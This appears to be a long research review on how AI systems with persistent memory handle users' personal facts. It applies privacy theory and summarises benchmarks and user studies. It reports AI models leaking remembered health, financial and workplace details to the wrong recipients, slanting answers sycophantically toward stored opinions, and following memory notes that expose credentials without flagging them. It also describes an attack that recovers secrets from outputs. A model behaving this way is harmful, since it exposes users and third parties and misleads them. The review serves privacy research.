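Suppose the user from the pregnancy example asks an assistant to tell their manager that they will be away next Tuesday. The assistant's memory holds all three entries: no alcohol, no soft cheese or raw fish, and a hospital appointment every fourth Tuesday. It drafts a message saying the user has a hospital appointment, and the user reads the draft before sending it. This would be unremarkable in most workplaces. The user is both subject and sender, the manager is the recipient, the information type is a medical appointment without details, and the transmission principle is that the user approves the wording.

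| Parameter changed | New version of the flow | Probable judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Type | The draft mentions a possible pregnancy | Inappropriate, since employees normally decide when to announce one |
| Recipient | The message goes to the whole team | The team needs the date but hardly the reason |
| Subject | The appointment is the user's sister's | Doubtful, since the sister has no dealings with this employer |
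| Sender | The hospital writes to the manager | A breach of medical confidentiality, unless the user asked for it |
| Transmission principle | The assistant sends the message without showing it to the user | Doubtful, since the user might have removed the word "hospital" |

Because only the change of type alters what kind of information the manager gets, a filter that searches drafts for health terms would treat the other four versions like the original. It would also block a request for maternity leave, which tells the same manager about the same pregnancy but is appropriate because the user has decided to announce it.

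The further step matters when no norm clearly covers what the assistant does. Suppose it adds medical reasons to every absence request because managers approve those faster. The user gets some quick approvals, but the manager learns things that could affect a promotion. Users who noticed would also become wary of asking the assistant about their health, which would undermine one of the purposes of health advice. Planning a work trip around the appointment without mentioning it is better. This still moves the entry from a health setting into a work setting, but the user gets suitable dates and the employer learns nothing unless someone notices that the user is never free on the fourth Tuesday of the month.

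### Why assistants fit the theory badly

An assistant has no single role. A user may ask the same system about a rash in the morning and a contract in the afternoon. In older settings, people could tell that the norms had changed because they were talking to someone else, such as a solicitor instead of a doctor. With persistent memory, the system can retrieve what the user said about the rash while helping with the contract, without passing it to anyone new.

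The same person can also fill several parameters. When an assistant reminds users of their own diet, the user is the subject, the original sender and the final recipient. Users do object to being told what they have already said, as the interviews below show, though it is hard to see how this could breach their privacy. Nissenbaum describes a proposal by the computer scientist Anupam Datta to add a parameter for use, and writes that she is increasingly persuaded. She was concerned about company takeovers, which can give the buyer control of data even where rules restrict its flow between the two companies. The extra parameter would also help with memory, because retrieval is often a new use by a recipient that already has the information.

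A more basic difficulty is that people have not yet settled on norms for talking to assistants. The usual remedy is to find an older setting that resembles the new one, as Nissenbaum did when she compared web search with using a public library. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis doubts that such comparisons would persuade a court, since Google could just as well describe the people searching as its customers, or as a product for its advertisers. An assistant resembles both a secretary, who is expected to bring up a Tuesday appointment when planning a trip, and a diary, which is not expected to bring up anything. The two comparisons therefore suggest different norms for when an assistant should use what it remembers.

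Some philosophers think contextual integrity is too attached to existing norms to judge how assistants use remembered facts. In *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, van de Poel (2022) argues that the theory's conservatism may be a problem where technology raises new kinds of moral question. Nissenbaum had already relaxed the method in her 2019 article, which lets one describe a flow of information and then consider interests, values and purposes directly, without first finding an older practice to compare. This makes the theory usable for assistants, but it gives up the comparison with an established norm, which was the part most likely to produce a definite answer.

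### What users consider appropriate

In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States who used assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini at least twice a week, or had done so before cutting back. Disabled people often have to disclose something personal to get useful help. Many participants disclosed as little as possible by describing a need, such as text that suits a screen reader, without naming a diagnosis.

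Six participants found it easier to tell an assistant about their disability than to tell a person, largely because they didn't expect it to judge them. Three told it less than they would tell someone they trusted, because they were thinking of the company that stores the chats. Taheri and colleagues conclude that both groups had similar norms but applied them to different recipients. This fits a 2026 survey they cite from the American Foundation for the Blind, in which 60% of respondents would rather have an AI tool than a person read their sensitive documents, provided that the tool didn't keep or share the images. If the images went to a technology company, only 17% of disabled respondents still preferred the AI tool. One interviewee had written their disability into an assistant's instructions. They were later quickly rejected for an internship at the company that made it, and wondered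 whether the company had looked at their history. Nothing in the study suggests that it had, but users cannot easily rule it out.

Seven participants welcomed memory because it saved them from repeating themselves. But assistants also used remembered facts in the wrong places. One participant had told an assistant that caregivers set things out in the morning, and now whenever it suggests drinking water, it adds a reminder to have them loosen the bottle cap. Another, who did research for clients, found that the assistant had wrongly recorded organisations as their employers. The first participant had also set up a separate persona for nutrition, but when they asked the same assistant about dinner with a friend, it objected that the place didn't fit their diet. Only the user received any of these answers, so a test that counts disclosures to outsiders would have missed these problems.

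Two participants judged such reminders by whether they were relevant to the current question, and one of them also wanted the assistant to say where it got the fact and why it was mentioning it. The interviewer suggested a control that would let users mark whether each message should be remembered. Of the eight people who discussed it, four declined, and one explained that they couldn't define in advance when a fact would matter. This is a serious problem for any rule fixed when a fact is stored, because whether it is appropriate to use the fact depends on a later conversation that the user cannot foresee.

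The study is small, and most participants were experienced with technology. They also described only the incidents they had noticed and remembered. Two of the three who focused on the company were among the lightest users, so the difference between the groups may partly reflect experience.

A larger survey, *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, seems at first to contradict the theory. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 300 American ChatGPT users to rate 30 scenarios each, in which an outside organisation received their ChatGPT conversations. The scenarios randomly varied the organisation, its location, its purpose, the content of the chats and three safeguards: consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details.

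The average rating for appropriateness was 37.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. Collecting the data without telling the user lowered the rating by about four points compared with asking for consent in advance, and leaving identifying details in lowered it by two. The rating did not change detectably with the recipient (a hospital or an insurance company), the purpose (research or advertising), or whether the chats concerned health. Earlier surveys by Nissenbaum and Kirsten Martin had found people sensitive to all five parameters.

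The sample was large enough to detect a difference of about three points between recipients, so a lack of data probably doesn't explain the result. Fatigue might explain it, since the median participant finished the survey in 17 and a half minutes, which leaves at most 35 seconds to read each paragraph-long scenario and give two ratings. The reported figures should also be treated with some caution, because the results table appears to repeat the numbers for two of the recipients as those for China and the European Union, and the text and table disagree on whether removing identifying details affected appropriateness.

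The interviews suggest another explanation. Participants had detailed views on how an assistant should use a fact, because they dealt with that every day, but only general views on what companies do with data. The scenarios that Tran and colleagues used all concerned data going to outsiders, so they are little help in judging whether an assistant may reuse a memory. A more relevant question in the same survey had participants rate how willing they were to give chatbots access to different records in return for more personalised answers. Chat history averaged 62.9 out of 100, search history 34.9 and email 16.6. The recipient and the purpose were the same each time, so people evidently distinguish between types of information when the question is about the assistant itself. The low score for email is also a reason to be cautious about connecting assistants to other sources of data.

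### Too thin or too open

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, examined nine studies that applied contextual integrity to language models and concluded that none applied it fully. Seven specified all five of the theory's parameters. But all nine used substitutes for norms, such as statutes or the opinions of survey participants, and none asked whether a norm was legitimate.

Legality and people's preferences can both give the wrong answer about whether an information flow is appropriate. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal but could still violate the stranger's privacy. People may dislike a rule that makes doctors report certain diseases, even though the rule serves public health. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also warn that a model's judgement of a flow can change when someone rewords the question or reorders the possible answers, so the result of a test with a single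 wording may depend on that wording.

They accept that parts of the theory can be useful separately, provided researchers say that they are only borrowing from it. Nissenbaum likewise allows people to accept her earlier claims without the later ones. These concessions justify a modest tool, but they don't make a survey average a norm. Taheri and colleagues respond to the criticism by example. They asked members of one community to explain their reasoning, and came up with questions about how a stored fact relates to the present conversation instead of a list of forbidden topics. Their twelve interviews can't settle the norms for everyone else, though. A practical reply is that an assistant has to decide within seconds and can't convene the panel of experts that Shvartzshnaider and Duddu want, so its designers need some simplified rule. The criticism then applies mainly to how the designers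 choose that rule and what they claim for it.

Diamantis, a law professor, has the opposite worry, that the more fully a judge applies the theory, the more values the judge has to weigh, including freedom, wealth, security and efficiency. Because the theory does not rank these values, almost any result becomes defensible, which favours companies that can afford to argue every case. Prégent (2025), in *Why you should not use CI to evaluate socially disruptive technology*, similarly warns that an ill-intentioned evaluator could manipulate the outcome. Diamantis notes that thin applications, in which computer scientists stop after the first step, avoid much of this vagueness, but does not argue that any rival theory would do better.

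Diamantis also expects that data practices that survive a legal challenge will become part of the background against which judges assess later ones. This objection seems the most serious for persistent memory. Companies have already switched memory on by default for many users. If people get used to seeing health details in unrelated chats, the practice may look normal before anyone has asked whether it should be. Justice Alito's reasoning in Jones has the same weakness, because it relied on what people expect of the police.

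### What each framework misses

Mosaic theory concerns how much a collection of records reveals, while contextual integrity concerns whether each flow of information suits its setting. If an assistant tells a user's manager that the user asked how to find a divorce lawyer, it plainly breaks a norm, but a rule about accumulation would not cover the disclosure because it involves a single entry. Such a rule can also flag appropriate uses. For example, someone with a long illness may want an assistant to read five years of symptoms together, as a doctor would.

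The pregnancy entries show the opposite failure. The recipe preference came from a chat about cooking, the appointment came from one about the calendar, and the assistant returns each only to the user who supplied it. Each of these flows is appropriate when judged on its own.

*Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) describes a memory system with the same limitation. Each stored item carries a list of the people who were present when the system recorded it, and the system adds the item to the model's input only if everyone in the current conversation is on that list. No forbidden item got through in 79 synthetic scenarios, which the rule guarantees if the lists are correct. If a manager joined a conversation, the system would therefore never add an appointment from a private chat. But when the user is alone, the rule admits everything, and the model can combine all three entries. A summary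 that merges facts from several conversations has no single audience to check, so Liu withholds such summaries from everyone but the system's owner.

Nissenbaum anticipated part of the problem when she argued that one party recording ten shopping trips is different from ten people seeing one trip each. Her argument is close to Judge Ginsburg's reasoning in Maynard. She also discusses the retailer Target, which inferred from purchases which customers were pregnant. She argues that the norms for pregnancy should apply to that inference, and may even justify tighter limits on the purchase records behind it. Companies tend to assume instead that if they may use records of vitamins and toiletries, they may use whatever those records reveal. By Nissenbaum's standard, an assistant should handle a guess that the user is pregnant as carefully as if the user had told it.

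This closes much of the gap between the two frameworks, but someone first has to notice that the entries support the conclusion. The five parameters describe a flow once its content is known, but they don't show how to discover what a set of recipes and dates implies. Nissenbaum acknowledges that raw signals such as mouse clicks are even harder to handle, because they appear to mean nothing in any setting and so fall under no norm. The older concern with accumulation is useful here because it gives a designer a reason to check a large store even when every item looks innocent.

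### A limit on the police and an assistant the user chose

Judges applied mosaic reasoning to tracking to restrain the police, and there are good arguments against applying it to an assistant. The police can arrest people, and Antoine Jones had no chance to refuse the tracker on his wife's Jeep. An assistant's user can usually turn memory off, and many keep it on because they want the facts to accumulate. Even under the Fourth Amendment, the police need no warrant if a person freely agrees to a search. The remedies of requiring a warrant and excluding evidence from trial also don't fit an assistant that uses its memory to plan a dinner. Defenders of data companies go further and claim a right to draw conclusions from any information they lawfully hold. Nissenbaum reports that they cite the First Amendment, which protects free speech, but she rejects the idea that lawful possession settles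 the question.

However, courts relied on this reasoning before they used it to limit the police. In Halkin, Judge Robb worried about what a foreign government could piece together, and the rap-sheet decision kept Charles Medico's record from journalists. Neither ruling depended on treating the collection as a Fourth Amendment search. The judges' point about collections applies to anyone who can read them, including a company or its software, so a designer can accept it without also adopting a warrant requirement.

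The user's choice is also weaker than it sounds. Many people just keep the default settings, and the relatives and colleagues who appear in someone else's chats never made a choice at all. One blind participant in the disability study said they could be cautious because they had a sighted spouse and a paid interpreting service, which many blind people lack. In Chatrie, Justice Kagan refused to treat the ordinary use of a phone as a surrender of privacy. That ruling binds only the government, but its reasoning carries over fairly well to AI assistants, because a request for a recipe is a poor reason to presume consent to every conclusion the recipe might support.

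In her theory of contextual integrity, Nissenbaum treats a warrant as a transmission principle, under which information may move to the police if a judge finds probable cause. The constitutional warrant requirement is then one norm among many, written for an especially powerful recipient. The nearest equivalent for an assistant is probably the user's request. Someone who asks for a dinner menu has given the assistant a reason to read the entries about food, but not the one about a hospital appointment. The comparison is imperfect because a judge is independent of the police, whereas the company that builds the assistant also decides how broadly to interpret the request.

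The doctrine's usefulness may depend on whether the recipient is the assistant or the company behind it. The assistant resembles a secretary whom the user hired to know the whole diary. People judge a secretary mainly by what they bring up and to whom, and contextual integrity suits that better than counting records does. The company holds the diaries of millions of people, can change its own terms and may have to answer warrants, as Google did with Location History. For the company, the cases about collections are the better guide, because the size of the store is a danger even if the assistant never says anything out of place.

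## How often do assistants reveal remembered facts where they do not belong?

Since late 2025, several research groups have given language models a store of facts about an invented person, set them an everyday task and checked which facts affected the answer. Their reported failure rates range from a few per cent to 100%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each group counts as a failure.

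### Letters on a user's behalf

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model writing on a user's behalf shares only what suits the recipient, a question drawn from contextual integrity. The researchers generated ten adult profiles, each built around three life events, such as a promotion or a spouse's affair. The profiles average about 147 attributes across nine areas, including health, money, housing and legal matters. The researchers also wrote 49 tasks, each with a purpose and a recipient, such as applying to a loan officer for a bank loan.

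An attribute can be necessary for one task and inappropriate for another, so each pair of attribute and task needs its own label. Each profile has thousands of pairs, so Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-5 label them. It judged every pair in three roles, based on the types of people in Alan Westin's privacy surveys. The fundamentalist distrusts organisations that ask for personal data, the pragmatist weighs benefits against intrusion, and the unconcerned person generally trusts those who ask. GPT-5 gave ten answers in each role and could abstain. The researchers kept a label only if all the answers agreed. For a typical task, that left about seven attributes that the message had to include, 84 that it had to leave out and 56 that did not count either way.

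Each model then received the whole profile as a list of memories in a format taken from ChatGPT and wrote each message five times. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, counted an attribute as revealed only if the message stated its full value.

| Model | Attributes revealed at least once where inappropriate | Necessary attributes included, on average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
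| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The middle column shows the share of attributes that turned up at least once, in any task and any of the five versions, in a message where they did not belong. Qwen3's 69% is therefore not the share of its messages that contained a leak. An average attribute was off limits in about 26 tasks, so each model had about 130 chances to reveal it. If leaks were spread evenly, GPT-5 would reach its 25% by revealing a given off-limits attribute in only one message in 450. But each message had about 84 such attributes to leak, so at that rate roughly one message in six would contain a leak.

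The total therefore grows with use. GPT-5 had inappropriately revealed 0.1% of the attributes after one task and 9.6% after 40. Running every prompt five times raised the figure to 25.1%, because the model leaked different attributes in response to the same prompt. These percentages cover disclosures to all recipients combined. No single recipient sees everything, since the landlord gets one letter and the bank another.

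Many leaked facts were on the same subject as the task. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 81.7% of the financial details it needed, but also 14.3% of those it should not have received. Other leaks are harder to explain. A message to an emergency room about the user's symptoms mentioned a withheld bonus of $3,500, and a letter negotiating a lease told the landlord that the user's nursing licence had been suspended.

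The labels are the weakest part of the design, because they rest on agreement between three roles played by one model, GPT-5, rather than between people. Mireshghallah and colleagues relied on earlier findings that models label information about as cautiously as people do, or more so. If GPT-5 was more cautious, some of the violations are messages that many users would be willing to send. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, and judging it by its own labels may have made its results look better. The strict judge undercounts violations, since it would have passed a letter that hinted at trouble with a professional licence.

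Workplace agents, which fetch documents themselves, seem to have a similar problem. In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues simulated office tasks in which an agent had to pass on the essential content and withhold sensitive material. They found violation rates between 15.8% and 50.9%.

### As the store grows

Mireshghallah and colleagues also varied how much the model remembered. For five profiles, they kept the number of necessary attributes constant and gradually added inappropriate ones. GPT-5's violations rose steadily, but it included no more of the necessary attributes.

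In real use, leaks might instead increase over the months because the user's affairs become more sensitive. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) ran an email assistant through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company, as the company approached collapse. Violations accumulated whether or not the assistant had a memory.

To separate the two effects, the researchers froze the assistant's memory after every 200 interactions and gave it the same 40 test messages each time. They attributed a violation to memory only if the same model answered safely without it and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item. They compared eight memory designs on Enron mailboxes and on two invented workplaces, a medical practice and a university registrar's office, with about 4,000 interactions each. In the invented workplaces, designs that search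 widely through old material reached violation rates of roughly 30% to 50%. A design that favours recent exchanges mostly stayed between 10% and 20%, however long the history. The Enron rates were lower but followed the same pattern. Violation rates generally still rose when the researchers shuffled the order of the interactions, so the increase depends mainly on how much the system has stored.

The researchers picked test messages on which at least one design had already failed, so these rates do not estimate how often ordinary requests go wrong. With randomly chosen messages, the rates were lower but still rose. The assistants served whole offices, so a typical failure was giving one patient's details to another. A personal assistant has a single user, but it also remembers facts about that user's relatives and colleagues, and it could mix them up in much the same way.

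Designs that often retrieved summaries tended to do worse than those that retrieved the original text. In one case, the system had read two emails, one giving an employee £15,000 in severance and the other giving a colleague £25,000. It summarised these as a range of £15,000 to £25,000 for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant replied "You will receive £20,000", a promise that neither email supported. Unlike in the pregnancy example, where the conclusion might well be true, combining records here misled a third person as well as revealing something about two people's pay.

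More memory can cause harm even if none of the new material is sensitive. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested agents that work directly on a user's computer and keep notes in plain text files. One note described a routine that would expose passwords or similar credentials, and the researchers varied only the amount of unrelated, harmless material around it. Adding more of it made failures more frequent in all seven combinations of model and platform. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest increase, while GPT-5.4's failure rate levelled off at 10% on one platform and reached 30% on the other. Small differences between models mean little because there were only 20 test routines. No agent pointed out the problem in any test. Failures probably increased because safety instructions carry less weight in a longer input, and because routine talk of configurations and services makes the credentials look ordinary.

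### Answers that only the user sees

Some of the disabled users Taheri and colleagues interviewed complained that assistants brought up old facts in unrelated chats. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of failure, under the name cross-domain leakage. It occurs when a memory from one part of a user's life inappropriately affects an answer about another, even if only the user sees the answer.

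The benchmark has 500 cases, each with a question and four to 16 memories. In 200 of them, the memories include material from other areas that the question does not call for. Another 200 test whether stored beliefs distort an answer. In the last 100, a good answer requires at least one of the memories. A language model scored the answers. In the first two groups, a case counted as failed if any of three replies was bad.

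| Model | Cross-domain leakage | Sycophancy | Failure to use needed memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4 | 86.0% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 91.0% | 100% | 12.0% |
| Median of all 18 models | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

The worst leakage was from education and formative experiences into questions about health, where the models failed in about 61% of cases. Some failures began when the question shared a word or phrase with a memory. In others, the model applied the user's circumstances to someone else the user had asked about. When Pulipaka and colleagues paired each question with memories from a different case, failures fell by a factor of two to 12. The models were therefore reacting to particular connections between a question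 and a memory rather than simply repeating whatever memories they were given.

Those connections were deliberate. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the cases, and a search procedure repeatedly changed them to find the versions on which three other models failed most clearly. The researchers then checked the best ones on further models and had people review every case for realism. Because the cases were selected to be hard, the median of 53% is a poor guide to how often models fail in an average conversation. The figure is also higher because a case counts as failed if even one of three replies is bad. A model that fails 53% of cases under this rule may give bad replies as little as 22% of the time.

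The ranking of the models is more reliable than the rates. Six people compared answers from eight of the models, and their ranking agreed closely with the automatic one. The models still failed when the same questions came at the end of longer conversations.

### Stored beliefs

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to tell people what they want to hear. Memory can cause it even when nothing in the question shows what the user wants to hear. Suppose an assistant has stored that a user considers pensions a waste of money. Months later, the user asks how to split a pay rise between saving and spending. A sycophantic answer would leave pensions out or play them down, and the user would have no reason to suspect this because they hadn't mentioned pensions in the question.

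Pulipaka and colleagues wrote neutral questions of this kind and paired them with memories of the user's opinions, identity or claimed expertise. Twelve of the 18 models failed in more than 95% of cases, and the best model, GPT-5.2, still failed in 59%. Failures were most common, at 94.9%, when the answer could confirm how users saw themselves. Without the memories, the models failed much less often.

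A search procedure selected these cases because models failed on them, so it is hard to accept Pulipaka and colleagues' suggestion that the results come close to the risk in real use. The three-reply rule matters less here, since a model that fails 97.8% of cases must fail at least 72% of the time on a single reply. The pattern also held for a somewhat newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, when Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on seven models in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*. The average sycophancy rate across the seven was 96.5%. Sorting the memories under subject headings reduced leakage by up to 8.8 percentage points on average but barely affected sycophancy.

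This misuse of memory is probably harder for users to notice than an unwanted reminder about their diet. If the system guessed the stored belief wrongly, the user may get slanted answers because of an opinion they never held.

### Withholding what the task needs

A model can also avoid leaks by hardly using its memory. GPT-4o had the lowest violation rate in CIMemories, but it left out 56% of the attributes that its messages needed, more than any other model. In PersistBench, it leaked in only 13% of cases but failed in 53% of those that required a memory. Such a failure could endanger the user in the pregnancy example if an assistant booked them a set dinner without telling the restaurant to leave out soft cheese and raw fish.

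The CIMemories figures probably exaggerate the problem. The judge required the full value of an attribute, so a message telling a doctor that the user's blood pressure was back to normal would count as an omission if it left out the reading. GPT-5 also decided which attributes were necessary, and a recipient might have needed fewer.

Simple remedies tend to reduce leakage but make assistants leave out more of the remembered facts they need. When Mireshghallah and colleagues told GPT-5 to include only the absolute minimum, it leaked less but also left out more of what the task needed. Pulipaka and colleagues gave models only the memories whose meaning was close enough to the question, as many retrieval systems do. Raising the similarity threshold from 0% to 60% cut leakage from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but failures to use needed memories rose from 20% to 97%. Hannoon and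 colleagues used a threshold of 50%, which reduced leakage from 56.2% to 24.4% but raised failures to use needed memories from 23.3% to 71.3%.

Similarity is a poor guide to relevance. A request to plan a week away has little in common with a note about a hospital appointment every fourth Tuesday, but the plan depends on when the appointment falls. Having another model choose the memories had a less drastic effect, reducing leakage from 50% to 31% and raising the opposite failure from 19% to 27%, with almost no effect on sycophancy. Instructions that a program had refined using examples of failures gave the best balance. They told the model to distinguish relevant memories from irrelevant ones and never to treat the user's opinions as facts.

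The conflict between using needed memories and withholding others does not look inevitable. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to use a needed memory in only 2% of cases and leaked in 18%, better than most models on both counts. Across all 18 models, the two abilities were only weakly related. Step-by-step reasoning may help, though the evidence is mixed. In CIMemories, the reasoning version of a Qwen3 model leaked less without leaving out noticeably more. In PersistBench, a larger Qwen3 model leaked in 91% of cases with reasoning and 76% without it.

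### Traces of a fact nobody mentions

The judge in CIMemories looked for remembered facts in the words of a message. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* examines what such a judge misses. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote messages for the CIMemories tasks with random selections from a set of 15 memories in its input. The researchers trained a small model on these messages to predict whether a given memory had been in the input.

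The trained model detected 64% of the memories that were present and wrongly reported 32% of those that were absent. A judge looking for explicit mentions detected 8% and wrongly reported about 2%. At the judge's false alarm rate, the trained model detected 14%. In one example, Claude wrote an email explaining a user's changing productivity to a review committee. The email didn't mention two books on adoption that the user had read, but the trained model detected that this memory had been in the input.

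An ordinary recipient could not carry out this attack, because it requires knowing which memories are possible and collecting many outputs from the same model with and without them. The test covered only one profile and one model, and an attacker who guesses correctly about two-thirds of the time cannot reliably tell what is in a user's memory. The result matters more for interpreting the other tests. If a judge finds no leak, the message does not state the fact, but the fact may still have affected what the model wrote.

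The researchers used secret numbers to examine a possible cause. They told eight models to keep a number private, then asked for harmless output such as lists of random numbers. Most models avoided the secret more than chance would predict, which helped to reveal it. The most successful attack recovered a four-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 in 82% of trials.

Stricter instructions could make matters worse. With a short request for privacy, the attacker correctly guessed 5% of the digits in Claude's two-digit secrets, below the 10% expected from chance. With a long, emphatic confidentiality policy, the attacker guessed 64%. When the number was an entry in a memory file, the attack failed on Claude but still got 66% of the digits from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ordinary memories differ from secret numbers because a model rarely has to avoid one particular string, but the experiment is a reason to doubt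 that firmer confidentiality instructions will always help.

### Harmless training, weaker privacy

A model's results on these tests may not last, because companies keep adjusting their models. They often do this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) studied how fine-tuning on examples that contain no privacy violations affects a model's handling of personal information.

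Researchers wrote 3,000 requests to an office assistant and two good responses to each. In one, the assistant used whatever emails and files seemed relevant without asking, and in the other it asked for permission first. The researchers fine-tuned copies of six models on each type of response, then tested them on unrelated situations using CIMemories and PrivacyLens. PrivacyLens has 493 scenarios in which an agent must decide what it may share.

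Training on the version that did not ask reduced accuracy on PrivacyLens by an average of 70.2% relative to the original models, and by 98.1% for GPT-4o mini. The loss on CIMemories was 15%. Models trained on the cautious version lost less than 1.5%. Since the requests were the same, fine-tuning alone cannot explain the difference. The worrying result is that the habit of using information freely, which suits an assistant working for its own user, carried over to situations involving strangers.

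Goel and colleagues then fine-tuned models on existing datasets unrelated to file access. After fine-tuning on conversations about emotional experiences, two small OpenAI models lost 20% and 24% of their accuracy on PrivacyLens. Customer support conversations had nearly as large an effect, while school mathematics problems had almost none. Adding irrelevant personal details to the emotional conversations made the drop in accuracy larger, which is a reason for caution about training on chats from personalised assistants.

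Standard checks would not have caught this. On a test of harmful agent behaviour, results for the models trained on emotional or support conversations changed by at most 2%, and the models' general knowledge stayed the same or improved. A company that ran only those checks before an update could release a model that handled its users' memories worse than the previous one. However, the evidence comes from GPT-4.1 and earlier models, and the drop was much smaller on CIMemories, the test closer to persistent memory.

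### Newer models

Most of these tests used models released between 2024 and early 2026, and companies have since replaced nearly all of those models. Developers' own reports could provide results for newer models, but their coverage is uneven. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) included an evaluation of contextual privacy, but Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026), which covers the model's successor, has no section on the subject.

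Both reports include results from Meta's general test of sycophancy, which does not measure memory. Claude Opus 4.6 went along with users inappropriately in 51.9% of cases in April, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 32.4% in July. OpenAI's models improved only from 47.6% to 45.5%. The original Muse Spark scored 62.9% in the first report and 57.9% in the second, so part of the apparent progress may come from changes to the test or its settings.

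In newer models, it may be easier to prevent explicit leaks than to keep a memory from influencing the rest of an answer. In the InferPriv test, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote replies under a privacy instruction. The CIMemories judge would have passed all of them, but a second model could work out the user's medical condition from some.

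## What do assistants store, and what should they store?

In the tests above, researchers decided what the assistant remembered. In a real product, the system makes most of those decisions. A study published in February 2026 appears to be the first by outside researchers to examine them.

### What ChatGPT wrote about its users

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT accounts of 80 people. They donated their ChatGPT histories, which they had requested under the GDPR, the European data protection law that entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. The 80 belong to a larger group that Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues recruited for *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) through a site for paid research tasks between July 2025 and January 2026. Everyone in that group had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and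 held at least 100 conversations, so the data leave out light users.

When ChatGPT saved a memory, it called an internal tool named "bio", and the call was recorded in the exported history. Dash and colleagues searched for these calls and matched each one to the user's message just before it. They found saved memories for 65 of the 80 people. Even in the conversations that produced memories, only about one message in 11 triggered one.

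The most quoted result is that the system wrote 96% of the entries without a request. Dash and colleagues detected requests by searching the user's message for terms such as "remember", "save" and "add to memory", and found 84. This search would miss "from now on, call me Sam" and could count "help me save money" as a request. The terms they list are all English, although 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. Even if the search missed as many requests as it found, the system would still have written about 92% of the entries unasked. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, found an even lower share of requests, 0.6%, among 12,112 entries from 766 users. Garimella used GPT-5 for the labelling and calls the analysis a first pass.

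The figure for personal data is less reliable. Dash and colleagues gave GPT-4o the GDPR's definitions and asked it to label each entry. It labelled 28% of entries as personal data and 7% as "special category" data, such as health, religion or political opinions. When two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with the model only 74% of the time. The instructions also classed a language preference as non-personal. Under the GDPR, any information relating to an identifiable person is personal data, so nearly everything in a named account's memory probably qualifies. The 28% is better read as a rough share of entries that contain identifying details.

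GPT-4o also found psychological information in 52% of entries, and here it agreed with the researchers 93% of the time. Some of these entries are intimate, such as one recording that a user felt lonely despite having friends and family. But 73% of the psychological entries fell under "desires", a category that includes ordinary preferences such as wanting a good work-life balance.

The finding that 84% of memories were grounded in what users had said is easy to misread, because 84% is the average share of a memory's words that appear somewhere in the user's history, including earlier memories. A long history contains most common words anyway, and an earlier mistake can count as support for a later one. The overlap was 47% when memories were compared only with the message that triggered them.

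In a better check, GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some entries in the last group came from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see, and others were guesses by ChatGPT. For example, when one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That guess is harmless and probably right, but a system that stores it might also store a guess that a user may be pregnant.

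### Rewriting the question

Dash and colleagues also built Attribution Shield, a tool that checks a message before the user sends it. A language model predicts what memory the message would produce, warns the user if that memory would be sensitive, and suggests a less personal wording. For example, it suggests replacing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" with a question about strategies for quitting cannabis.

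They adapted three open models to the job, either training them on about 87 examples from five users or putting ten examples in the prompt. The researchers rated about 80% of the best model's predicted memories as close to the ones ChatGPT had written. They also tested the rewriting on about 36 messages. By GPT-4o's ratings, 94% to 100% of the rewritten messages revealed less about the user than the originals, depending on the method. The researchers judged that about nine in ten still got an equally useful answer.

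The test compared how private the wordings were, but not whether ChatGPT would still write a memory after reading the new version. Another example in the study suggests that it might. When a user asked an impersonal question about what Schopenhauer meant by a remark on the knowing subject, ChatGPT recorded that the user was exploring Schopenhauer's concept of the subject. It could just as easily record that someone is looking into ways of quitting cannabis.

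The tool would do little for the user in the pregnancy example. It doesn't change a message if it finds no personal data, and a request for recipes without soft cheese or raw fish may contain none. It could turn the remark about alcohol into a question about alcohol-free drinks for a birthday dinner, but that would still be a clue to the pregnancy.

### A different memory since June 2026

ChatGPT's memory has changed a lot since these people donated their data. The study covers saved memories, the explicit list that ChatGPT writes during conversations. From April 2025, ChatGPT also had a background process that drew on past chats, which the "bio" traces do not capture. OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced in June 2026 that a much stronger version of this process would become the basis of memory. The new version combines many conversations into one body of remembered information and revises it over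 time, so "You’re going to Singapore in July" later becomes a note that the user went.

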